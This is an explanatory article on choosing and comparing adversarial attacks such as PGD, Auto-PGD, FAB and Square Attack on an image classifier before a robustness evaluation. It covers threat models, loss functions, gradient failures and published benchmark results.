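# Comparing adversarial attacks on one classifier before a robustness evaluation

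## What an attack shows about a classifier, and what it does not

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Robustness is a classifier's resistance to such changes. A robustness evaluation is meant to measure this resistance, usually by running an attack on a set of test inputs and counting how many the classifier still gets right. An attack is an algorithm that searches for a small change to each input that causes an error.

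Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack's search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attack searches for the fault deliberately, so the result depends on how well the attack searches as well as on the classifier. Because attacks differ a good deal, evaluators often run a pilot comparison, a small trial of several attacks on the classifier, before the main evaluation, the full run whose result they report.

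### Which changes count

A count of errors means little until the evaluator has said which changes the attacker may make. The threat model states these changes, along with the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources. Some attackers want any wrong answer, while a malware author needs a harmful program to be classified as harmless. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the whole model including its internal parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Evaluators commonly measure resources in queries. A query is one forward pass through the classifier, which computes its answer, or one backward pass, which computes how the answer would shift if each pixel changed a little.

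For images, the limit on what the attacker may change is usually a limit on size. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows, and a norm is the rule for measuring that change. Four norms are in common use. ℓ0 counts the pixels that change. ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squares), and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Take a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and compare a faint shift of the whole image with a drastic change to one pixel:

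| Change to the image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 8/255 | 1,024 | 32.1 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a standard setting for 32×32 colour photographs, lets an attacker change every value in the image by that amount but not flip one pixel from black to white. An ℓ0 budget of ten pixels allows only the second change. The two changes are almost the same size in ℓ2.

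A classifier can look strong under one norm and weak under another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier got 66.7% of the images right under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% under an ℓ1 budget of 12. Carlini and colleagues concede that none of these norms describes a real attacker very well. They defend using them because the definitions are precise enough to test, and because a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too.

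Once the norm and the budget ε are fixed, an adversarial example for an input x with correct class y is any valid input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε that the classifier does not assign to y. "Valid" means that the classifier could receive x′ as an input, so every pixel must be between 0 and 1.

### Two ways of counting

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error, so it depends on which inputs the evaluator attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks, divides by all test inputs and counts an input that the classifier already gets wrong as a success at distance zero. Under that convention, robust accuracy is exactly one minus the success rate. Other evaluators attack only the inputs that the classifier initially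 gets right.

The two conventions give different success rates for the same run. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack then makes it misclassify 450 of those 900. The success rate is 55% over all inputs, counting the 100 that were already wrong, or 50% over the inputs that were right at the start. Robust accuracy is 45% under either convention as long as it covers the whole test set, which is one reason to prefer it when comparing attacks.

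### Why an attack can only overestimate robustness

An evaluator would rather know a classifier's true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which no error exists anywhere within ε, than its measured accuracy under attack. True robust accuracy is known for a few small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turned the question of whether any allowed change causes an error into an optimisation problem that a solver can answer. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest, so true robust accuracy was 95.62%. This computation is infeasible for most classifiers of practical interest, so evaluators have to use an attack instead.

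When an attack returns a valid adversarial example, anyone can run the classifier on it and confirm that the input is not robust. When the attack returns nothing, there may be no adversarial example to find, or the attack may have missed it. For example, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports tests of a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy on unchanged images was 79.28%. One attack never succeeded, so the accuracy stayed at 79.28%, while another attack with the same ε reduced it to 20.44%.

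The same argument, applied input by input, orders the possible results. Let t(x) be 1 if no error exists within ε of x, and 0 otherwise. Let s_a(x) be 1 if the classifier is still right after attack a has done its work on x, and 0 if the attack has broken it. If t(x) is 1, no attack can succeed and every s_a(x) is 1 as well. If t(x) is 0, it cannot exceed anything. So t(x) is never larger than the smallest s_a(x) among the attacks in the pool (the set of attacks in the comparison), and that smallest value is never larger than the value for any one attack. Averaging over the test inputs preserves the order:

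**true robust accuracy ≤ per-example worst case ≤ robust accuracy under any single attack**

The middle term, the per-example worst case, counts an input as broken if at least one attack in the pool breaks it. It can be well below the lowest robust accuracy from any single attack. For example, seven of ten inputs might have an error within ε, with attack A breaking inputs 1 to 4 and attack B breaking inputs 3 to 6. Each attack alone then gives a robust accuracy of 60%, the worst case over both gives 40%, and the true robust accuracy is 30%.

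The ordering holds only if all the figures come from the same inputs, norm and ε, and every adversarial example is valid. These conditions are easy to break by accident. If an attack exceeds the budget or pushes a pixel outside its range and the evaluator still counts the result, the estimate can fall below the true value. When a classifier has a random component, a single misclassification is weak evidence because the output for the same input can change between runs. Croce and Hein averaged over five runs in such cases.

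Formal verification proves for individual inputs that no allowed change causes an error, so the share of inputs with a proof is a guaranteed lower bound on true robust accuracy. Large models still need to be tested with attacks, because exact proofs quickly require too much computation as networks grow, and faster approximate proofs fail on some inputs that are in fact robust, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains. The annual contest between verifiers still measures scalability, along with speed, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

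Where both kinds of evidence exist, they close in on the truth from above and below. Croce and Hein ran four attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on an MNIST classifier whose developers had trained it with provable guarantees in mind and had supplied a verified bound:

| Measurement on the same MNIST classifier | Inputs still right |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.38% |
| Weakest of the four attacks | 96.84% |
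| Second weakest | 95.32% |
| Second strongest | 94.88% |
| Strongest single attack | 93.97% |
| Per-example worst case over all four | 93.96% |
| Verified lower bound | 93.32% |

True robust accuracy must lie between 93.32% and 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 MNIST test images undecided. An evaluator who ran only the weakest attack would have counted 288 images as robust even though another attack in the pool found an error on them. Adding three attacks to the strongest one changed the result for only one image. Carlini and colleagues observe that the strongest attack's result is often this close to the per-example worst case in practice, but the toy example above shows that this is not guaranteed.

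### What a stronger attack buys

In ordinary testing, the error rate on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the general error rate, and more test inputs make it more precise. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that an error rate measured with an attack is biased downwards by whatever errors the attack misses. They call this shortfall the classifier's obscurity to that attack. More test inputs do not reduce it. If an attack misses half of the existing errors on 1,000 images, it will miss about half on 10,000, and the larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of a rate that is too low.

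A stronger attack gives a more accurate estimate of robust accuracy, because each additional valid adversarial example lowers the estimate towards the true value and none can take it below that value. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) checks this directly on classifiers with tight verified bounds. Corrections to a standard attack changed measured robust accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points, and in one case brought it within 0.46 points of the verified bound. Part of the gap between measured accuracy and the verified bound had therefore come from the attack missing adversarial examples.

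A high score may mean that the classifier has few errors within ε, or that it has many that this attack cannot find. Gradient masking, for instance, can hide errors by making the classifier's gradients useless for guiding the attack. An evaluator cannot tell from the score alone which explanation is right. Uesato and colleagues suggest a more manageable question, which is whether this attack would have found errors if the classifier had them.

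The one-sided error also limits what an evaluator can conclude when comparing two classifiers. Scionis and colleagues describe a shortcut for comparing a new classifier with an established one. The evaluator runs a set of attacks that takes little compute, at 4,000 queries per input, and rejects the new classifier if its score is already below what the established classifier scored at 12,000 queries. Further queries could only lower the new classifier's score, so stopping early saves queries without changing the result of the comparison. But the established classifier's score is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might pull it below the new classifier's. The rejection is therefore sound for this set of attacks, but extending it to true robustness requires assuming that the attacks work about as well on one classifier as on the other.

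### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

Attacks search for errors in two ways. A fixed-budget attack looks for an error within a given ε, typically by making the classifier's output as wrong as possible. It returns success or failure for each input at that ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error and returns the size of the change it finds.

The distance found by a minimum-norm attack gives more information than success or failure at a fixed ε. If the attack finds changes of size 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 on four inputs, measured robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 0.015, 50% at ε = 0.03 and zero at ε = 0.1. A single run therefore gives the entire robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each ε, or a binary search on the budget for each input. A pool can still contain both kinds of attack, because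 the evaluator can easily score a minimum-norm attack at a fixed ε by discarding every change larger than ε and counting those inputs as survivors. *σ-zero* (2024), which introduces a minimum-norm attack for ℓ0, uses this procedure.

An attack cannot find a change smaller than the smallest one that exists, so the measured accuracy curve lies on or above the true curve at every ε. Taking the smallest change found by any attack in the pool for each input gives the worst-case curve for that pool.

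### Why compare attacks before the main evaluation

A pilot comparison is useful because computing power is limited. Adding an attack to the per-example worst case can never make the estimate less accurate, so an evaluator with unlimited computing power would run every attack on every input. For ten attacks at 1,000 queries per input, that takes 100 million queries on a test set of 10,000. Running the same ten on 200 inputs takes 2 million queries, and running only the strongest of them on the full set takes another 10 million, for a total of about an eighth as many.

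Published rankings of attacks do not establish in advance which one will be strongest against a particular classifier. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest everywhere, since each makes assumptions about the model that may hold for one classifier and fail for another. Croce and Hein's results support this. Of the four attacks they compared, the one that did best on their MNIST classifiers was the weakest on most of their CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each attack, they also recorded the largest gap between a classifier's accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under the best attack. The gap was under 12 percentage points for the most dependable attack and 59, 70 and 89 points for the other three, which is large enough to make a classifier with no real robustness appear highly robust.

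A pilot can detect such failures even when the true robust accuracy is unknown. Valid attack results can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, so the attack with the lowest figure on a given set of inputs is the closest to the truth on those inputs. That figure may still be far too high if every attack in the pool fails for the same reason. An attack that gives the lowest figure by a narrow margin on 200 inputs also may not do so on the other 9,800.

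The evaluator therefore first lists candidate attacks that suit the threat model, then runs them on the same inputs under equal conditions and scores the results. The evaluator chooses one attack, or a combination, for the main evaluation only after checking that the best attack is strong in absolute terms, not just relative to the other candidates.

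## Drawing up the list of attacks to compare

The threat model rules out many candidates. An attack that shifts every pixel slightly is useless when the budget limits how many pixels may change, and an attack that needs gradients cannot run when the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. That still leaves many attacks to choose from. AttackBench alone covered more than 100 gradient-based attacks, as *σ-zero* notes, and many of them differ only in detail. A pilot comparison can include only a handful, so the evaluator needs to know how each attack searches and what makes the search fail.

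### Logits, loss and gradient

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. If z_i is the logit of class i and y is the correct class, the classifier's lead is z_y minus the highest other logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), which add up to 1.

Most attacks are designed to raise a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The loss is usually cross-entropy, CE = −log p_y, which developers also use in training. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇CE, is the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, which count as two queries.

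### One large step or many small ones

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss L once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

**x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))**

After taking its step, FGSM clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other ℓ∞ change within ε would raise it more. FGSM can fail when the loss curves within that distance. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 at the original image, trails by 1 halfway along the step and leads by 3 at the end. The classifier is wrong at the halfway point, but FGSM misses this error because it tests only the end. Carlini and colleagues point out that a weak form of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) can make the gradient curve this way around each image. They add that FGSM's inventors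 meant it to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, and that it should never be the only attack in an evaluation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

**x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)))**

Here η is the step size, and the projection P clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid range. Under ℓ2, the attack uses the gradient scaled to length one instead of its sign. PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget, and each restart draws a new one. Without the random start, the algorithm is called the Basic Iterative Method (BIM).

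PGD fails when its step size does not suit the classifier. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) tried six step sizes between ε/75 and ε before using PGD as a baseline, and settled on ε/10 for ℓ∞, ε/4 for ℓ2 and ε/2 for ℓ1. In their 2020 study of published defences, they found that the best step size also varied between classifiers. Extra iterations did not help much, because the loss levelled off early except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results.

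PGD also fails when the loss gradient gives no usable direction, which can happen simply because the classifier is very confident.

### How a lead of 20 spoils the cross-entropy gradient

The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

**∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i**

If the correct class's logit is 20 higher than its closest rival's on some image, and all other classes are far behind, the rival's probability is about e⁻²⁰, or 2×10⁻⁹. Since p_y falls short of 1 by the same amount, both weights in the sum are about 2×10⁻⁹ in size.

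In exact arithmetic this would not matter to an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient. But neural networks usually run in single precision, where the closest number below 1 is about 1 − 6×10⁻⁸, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the first term of the sum becomes zero. Single precision can represent 2×10⁻⁹ itself, so the rival's term stays nonzero.

The half of the gradient that survives rounding can have the wrong sign. If brightening a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 5 and the rival's at a rate of 1, the true gradient is proportional to 1 − 5 = −4, so the attack should darken the pixel. The rounded gradient is proportional to +1, so the attack brightens the pixel and the correct logit's lead grows. At a lead of roughly 90 to 100, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, so the whole gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move.

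Croce and Hein observed this on a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues, where the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective, although it changes none of the classifier's decisions because the highest logit stays the highest. The effect was larger on a ResNet-110 trained with its developers' own loss instead of cross-entropy. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 90.2% under PGD. Dividing the logits by a million lowered it to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it further to 2.5%.

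### Losses that compare logits directly

One remedy is to drop the probabilities and work with the lead itself. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

**CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y**

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient for the pixel in the example is −4 however large the lead, so it does not shrink as confidence grows. The gradient still scales with the logits, though, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask it too.

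Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale. Write z_(1), z_(2) and z_(3) for the three highest logits in descending order:

**DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))**

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant a multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a, so the loss doesn't change. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. For example, logits of 20, 0 and −5, with the first class correct, give a loss of −20/25 = −0.8. Dividing them by ten gives 2, 0 and −0.5, and the loss is still −2/2.5 = −0.8. The gradient remains usable at the original scale. The loss rises by 0.04 for each unit that the runner-up's logit rises, compared with 2×10⁻⁹ for cross-entropy.

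DLR needs at least three classes. A classifier with only two, such as spam and legitimate email, has no third logit, and using the second logit instead would make the loss −1 for every correct answer. For two classes, the plain Carlini-Wagner loss is the natural substitute. DLR can also stall when the second and third logits are equal, because the ratio is then −1 however far the top logit is above them.

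### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack that introduced the logit difference looks for a small ℓ2 change rather than any error within a fixed ε. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, write its objective as a sum to minimise over the change δ:

**‖δ‖² + c · max(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, 0)**

While the classifier is still right, the second term pushes the image towards an error. Once the classifier is wrong, that term is zero and the attack only has to shrink the change. The attack keeps pixels valid without clipping by writing the changed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. It optimises w with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each variable.

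The attack fails when the constant c is too small. Suppose a change of size δ reduces the lead to 1 − 2δ, so that the boundary lies at δ = 0.5. Minimising δ² + c(1 − 2δ) gives δ = c. With c = 0.1, the attack stops at δ = 0.1 and the classifier is still right. Reaching the boundary requires a c of at least 0.5, or at least 500 if the logits are divided by 1,000. The attack therefore has to search for a suitable c for each image, which takes a lot of computation. In Croce and Hein's ℓ2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it matched or beat every other attack in four of the 30 combinations of classifier and ε. In its worst case, it left robust accuracy 65.4 percentage points higher than the best attack did.

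### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD), from Croce and Hein's 2020 study, adjusts the step size as it goes. Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes in some of the previous movement:

**u = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)))**

**x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75(u − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾))**

The step size η starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. The attack decides whether to halve η at checkpoints that get closer together towards the end of the run. In a run of 100 iterations, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves η if it did not do so at the previous checkpoint and the highest loss so far has not risen since. After halving η, the attack goes back to the point with the highest loss and continues from there.

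With ε = 8/255, for instance, the first steps have size 16/255. At iteration 22, the attack keeps that size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss and the best loss has improved. If it halved the step at all eight checkpoints, the step size η would end at ε/128. The user only has to choose the number of iterations.

On 43 classifiers with ℓ∞ defences, APGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 when both used cross-entropy, 37 with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 35 with DLR. The average gains were modest. Compared with the PGD version that was most often the best, APGD lowered mean robust accuracy by 0.8 points with cross-entropy, 1.0 with Carlini-Wagner and 1.9 with DLR. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.5 points, from 54.00% to 48.53%, so the loss mattered more than the step-size rule.

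APGD fails when no loss gives a useful gradient. One such defence, k-winners-take-all, passes on only the largest values in a layer, so the output jumps as the input changes. Most of the classifiers on which ordinary PGD beat APGD had a related problem. PGD did best on them with a very large step of 2ε, which Croce and Hein compare to an informed random search.

### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

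An untargeted attack accepts any error and follows whichever wrong class is currently closest. That class may be a dead end while a more distant one has an error within ε. A targeted variant picks a wrong class t and tries to raise its logit above the correct one. For DLR, Croce and Hein use:

**targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)**

This targeted version needs at least four classes. They ran it once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, using that class as the target t. They counted any error as a success, even if the classifier didn't choose t.

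On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and the much larger ImageNet, targeted APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 points. Part of the difference may come from extra computing, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one had five. But the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine MNIST classifiers, despite having fewer runs. A targeted attack fails when all the reachable errors are in classes it did not try, and trying every class takes a lot of computing when there are a thousand.

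### Attacks that look for the smallest change

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) treats the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, as locally flat. At the current point it estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class l:

**d_l = |z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖_q**

The denominator uses the dual of the threat model's norm, which is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack. With a lead of 3 and a gradient difference of 6, the estimate is 0.5. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives 3,000/6,000, which is still 0.5, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect FAB, just as it doesn't affect DLR.

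FAB picks the wrong class with the nearest boundary and projects both the current point and the original image onto that boundary. It then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly to cross the boundary. Including the original image's projection keeps the search from drifting away from the original. Whenever the new point is misclassified, FAB records it and moves 10% of the way back towards the original. At the end, a short search along the line from the best result to the original image reduces the perturbation further. On the ResNet-110 that had 90.2% robust accuracy under PGD, Croce and Hein reduced robust accuracy to 0.3% with FAB, without rescaling anything.

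FAB fails when the flat approximation is meaningless, as on the k-winners-take-all classifier, where it never succeeded. It is also a poor choice for classifiers with a random component, because its results lie so close to the boundary that a small random variation can undo them. The standard version needs a gradient for every class, so it becomes slow and uses a lot of memory when there are many classes. A targeted version avoids this by considering one wrong class at a time.

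Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) is a simpler ℓ2 attack. Each iteration adds a gradient step of fixed length to the change δ and then rescales δ to a length ε_k. If the classifier misclassifies the current image, the next length is (1 − γ)ε_k; otherwise, it is (1 + γ)ε_k. With the usual γ of 0.05, ten misclassifications in a row shrink the change to about 60% of its length. DDN follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so it fails on overconfident classifiers for the same reason as PGD.

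The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends this alternation to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) describes each iteration as a PGD step within the current ε followed by an adjustment of ε. ε starts at infinity so that the search can first explore freely, according to *HO-FMN* (2024), and it shrinks for as long as the image stays misclassified. FMN uses a logit difference, which avoids the saturation of cross-entropy, but it still depends on informative gradients. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced the attack, reports that FMN found smaller changes than competing attacks under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but only matched its competitors under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, especially on robust models that may obscure their gradients.

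The ℓ0 norm is awkward for all gradient methods, because a count of changed values jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope. *σ-zero* replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

**ℓ0(δ) ≈ Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001**

A change of 0.3 to one input value contributes 0.99 to this sum, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and no change contributes nothing. The attack adds this sum, divided by the number of input values, to a logit-difference loss and follows the gradient of the total. After each step, it resets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. The attack raises it when the image is already misclassified, to make the change sparser, and lowers it otherwise. Without the resetting, the attack changes every input value by a small amount.

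On the most resistant CIFAR-10 classifier tested, σ-zero needed to change a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values, and FMN needed to change 52. The paper does not name a class of model on which σ-zero fails. σ-zero follows a gradient at every step, so it should fail on a classifier with uninformative gradients.

In the same experiments, an older method, the Brendel & Bethge attack, failed for a different reason. It found an error for only 14.7% of all test images on one CIFAR-10 classifier because it often could not find a misclassified point to start from. When given such a starting point, it succeeded on 100% of the same images.

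### Searching without gradients

Square Attack needs only the classifier's scores. It starts from an image with changes of ±ε. At each step, it picks a square at a random position, sets the changes inside it to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and runs the classifier once. It keeps the new image only if the correct class's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Because the attack doesn't compute gradients, flat or misleading ones don't affect it.

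Square Attack fails when it runs out of queries before it finds an error. The 20.44% robust accuracy mentioned earlier came from running it with 5,000 queries on the k-winners-take-all classifier. Croce and Hein got 8.0% on 500 images with 10,000 queries and ten restarts. Randomness in the classifier is harder to overcome, because chance can make a useless square look helpful. On one randomised CIFAR-10 defence, Square Attack left 78.61% of images correctly classified, even though each decision averaged 20 forward passes. APGD with cross-entropy, averaging 20 gradients per step, left 48.81%.

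If a classifier returns only a label or rounds its scores, Square Attack has no useful scores to compare, but the Boundary Attack still works. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the original image in random steps, keeping only those that preserve the error. Carlini and colleagues say that it often finds changes about as small as the best white-box attacks do. But it is slow, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that it may need hundreds of thousands of updates.

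### 576 attacks from six sets of parts

These attacks share many components, which raises the question of whether some combination of parts is best everywhere. Sheatsley and colleagues tested this by taking eight known attacks apart and recombining the pieces:

| Part of the attack | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner, DLR, or simply the correct class's logit |
| Saliency map (a rule that weights pixels using the gradients of several classes) | Two kinds, or none |
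| Norm that shapes each step | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Random start | Yes or no |
| Change of variables, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack | Yes or no |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient steps, Adam, Auto-PGD's rule or FAB's backward step |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. PGD, for example, uses cross-entropy, ℓ∞ steps, a random start and plain gradient steps, with no saliency map or change of variables.

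They ran all 576 attacks on seven datasets: one of phishing websites, two of network intrusions, one of malware, and the image sets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The inputs ranged from 41 to 3,072 features. For each dataset, they attacked an ordinary classifier and one adversarially trained with PGD. Every attack ran for 1,000 iterations in each of ten trials. The budget combined the size of the change with computing time, which was weighted by a factor θ between 0 and 2. Setting θ = 0 gives the usual threat model, which ignores computing time.

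To score the attacks, the team plotted the classifier's accuracy against the attack budget and marked the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. An attack's score is the area between its own curve and this lower envelope, so a smaller area means a stronger attack. None of the 576 attacks matched the envelope at every budget.

On MNIST, new combinations beat the familiar attacks. Under ℓ2, the strongest brought accuracy below 1% with half the budget of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and 68 combinations beat Carlini-Wagner. Under ℓ∞, the margin was only 8%. APGD with DLR came 17th, BIM 40th, APGD with cross-entropy 48th and PGD 49th.

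The order of the attacks carried over poorly to other settings, which matters more for a pilot comparison. The team compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. Rankings were fairly similar within one norm but not across norms, and they differed most between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ ranking on MNIST matched the one on Fashion-MNIST almost perfectly, and the rankings on the two intrusion datasets matched each other just as well. CIFAR-10's rankings did not resemble any other dataset's under any norm.

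Adversarial training could overturn the ranking of attacks on the same dataset. On MNIST, under ℓ2 and ignoring running time, the ten best attacks against the ordinary classifier had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the adversarially trained one. An evaluator who chose those ten to test the adversarially trained classifier would have used mostly weak attacks.

The team also tested 1,690 statements of the form "this option beats that one under this condition". About 90% were statistically significant, but many held only under the condition they specified. Attacks that used the change of variables did worse in all 86 significant comparisons involving it. The results for the choice of loss were less consistent. Cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of paired comparisons on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, 45 percentage points more often than on the ordinary one. Sheatsley and colleagues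 suggest that cross-entropy does well there because the classifier was trained against PGD examples built with the same loss.

Croce and Hein's results on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier trained with PGD agree with this, although their averages favour DLR. Their APGD reduced accuracy to 44.75% with cross-entropy and 46.03% with untargeted DLR. DLR's better average comes largely from other defences, some of which make the cross-entropy gradient almost useless.

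The study is a limited guide to particular attacks. All 576 attacks follow gradients, so it cannot show where a method like Square Attack would rank. Its version of FAB leaves out the pull towards the original image in each step. Scoring by area also favours attacks that do well at every budget, whereas many evaluations report a single ε. These choices affect which attack comes first, but they do not explain why the same 576 attacks, scored in the same way, ranked so differently across classifiers.

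### What a published ranking can do

Croce and Hein found the same instability when they compared FAB with other complete, unmodified attacks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 together, FAB had the lowest average robust accuracy under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but a different attack came second under each norm. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was best or tied for best in 13 of 15 cases under ℓ∞ and 14 of 15 under ℓ2, while FAB was best in 12 of 15 under ℓ1. These later measurements support Carlini and colleagues' 2019 warning that no attack is strongest everywhere.

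A ranking can still shorten the list. If it covers the same norm, similar data and similarly trained classifiers, it is reasonable to drop an attack that always comes near the bottom. FGSM is easy to drop because PGD repeats the same kind of gradient step many times. The evaluator cannot use the ranking to predict which of the remaining attacks will be strongest on a new classifier, especially one with an unusual architecture or loss. Whatever is new about the classifier may disable the top-ranked attack, so the evaluator still has to test the remaining attacks on the classifier itself.

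### Choosing attacks that fail for different reasons

A list of attacks protects against the failure of one only if it includes another that does not fail for the same reason. Four classifiers from Croce and Hein's study illustrate this. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. The last row is a defence by Chan and colleagues that regularises the network's gradients during training.

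| Classifier | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% |
| ResNet-110 with its own loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% |

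Cross-entropy fails on the first two classifiers, FAB fails on the last two, and Square Attack fails on the last one. Targeted DLR does well on three classifiers, but on k-winners-take-all it leaves accuracy 12 points higher than Square Attack does.

More versions of PGD would not have helped with the second row. On that ResNet-110, Croce and Hein ran PGD with cross-entropy at two step sizes, one five times the other, and got 90.2% both times. Both versions used the same useless gradient. Adding near-copies makes a list look thorough but doesn't improve the chance of finding an error. Carlini and colleagues give the example of BIM and PGD, which differ only in the random start, and advise replacing one with a different approach. Step sizes, restarts and optimiser settings are part of tuning one candidate and should not count as separate candidates.

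A sound list therefore varies the loss, the search method and the use of gradients. For ℓ∞ or ℓ2 with full access, the four attacks in the table already do this, and Croce and Hein combine them under the name AutoAttack. If the classifier has only two classes, the Carlini-Wagner loss can replace DLR. If the developers trained the classifier against one particular attack, the list needs other attacks too, because training may have made the classifier resist that attack without removing the errors that others can find.

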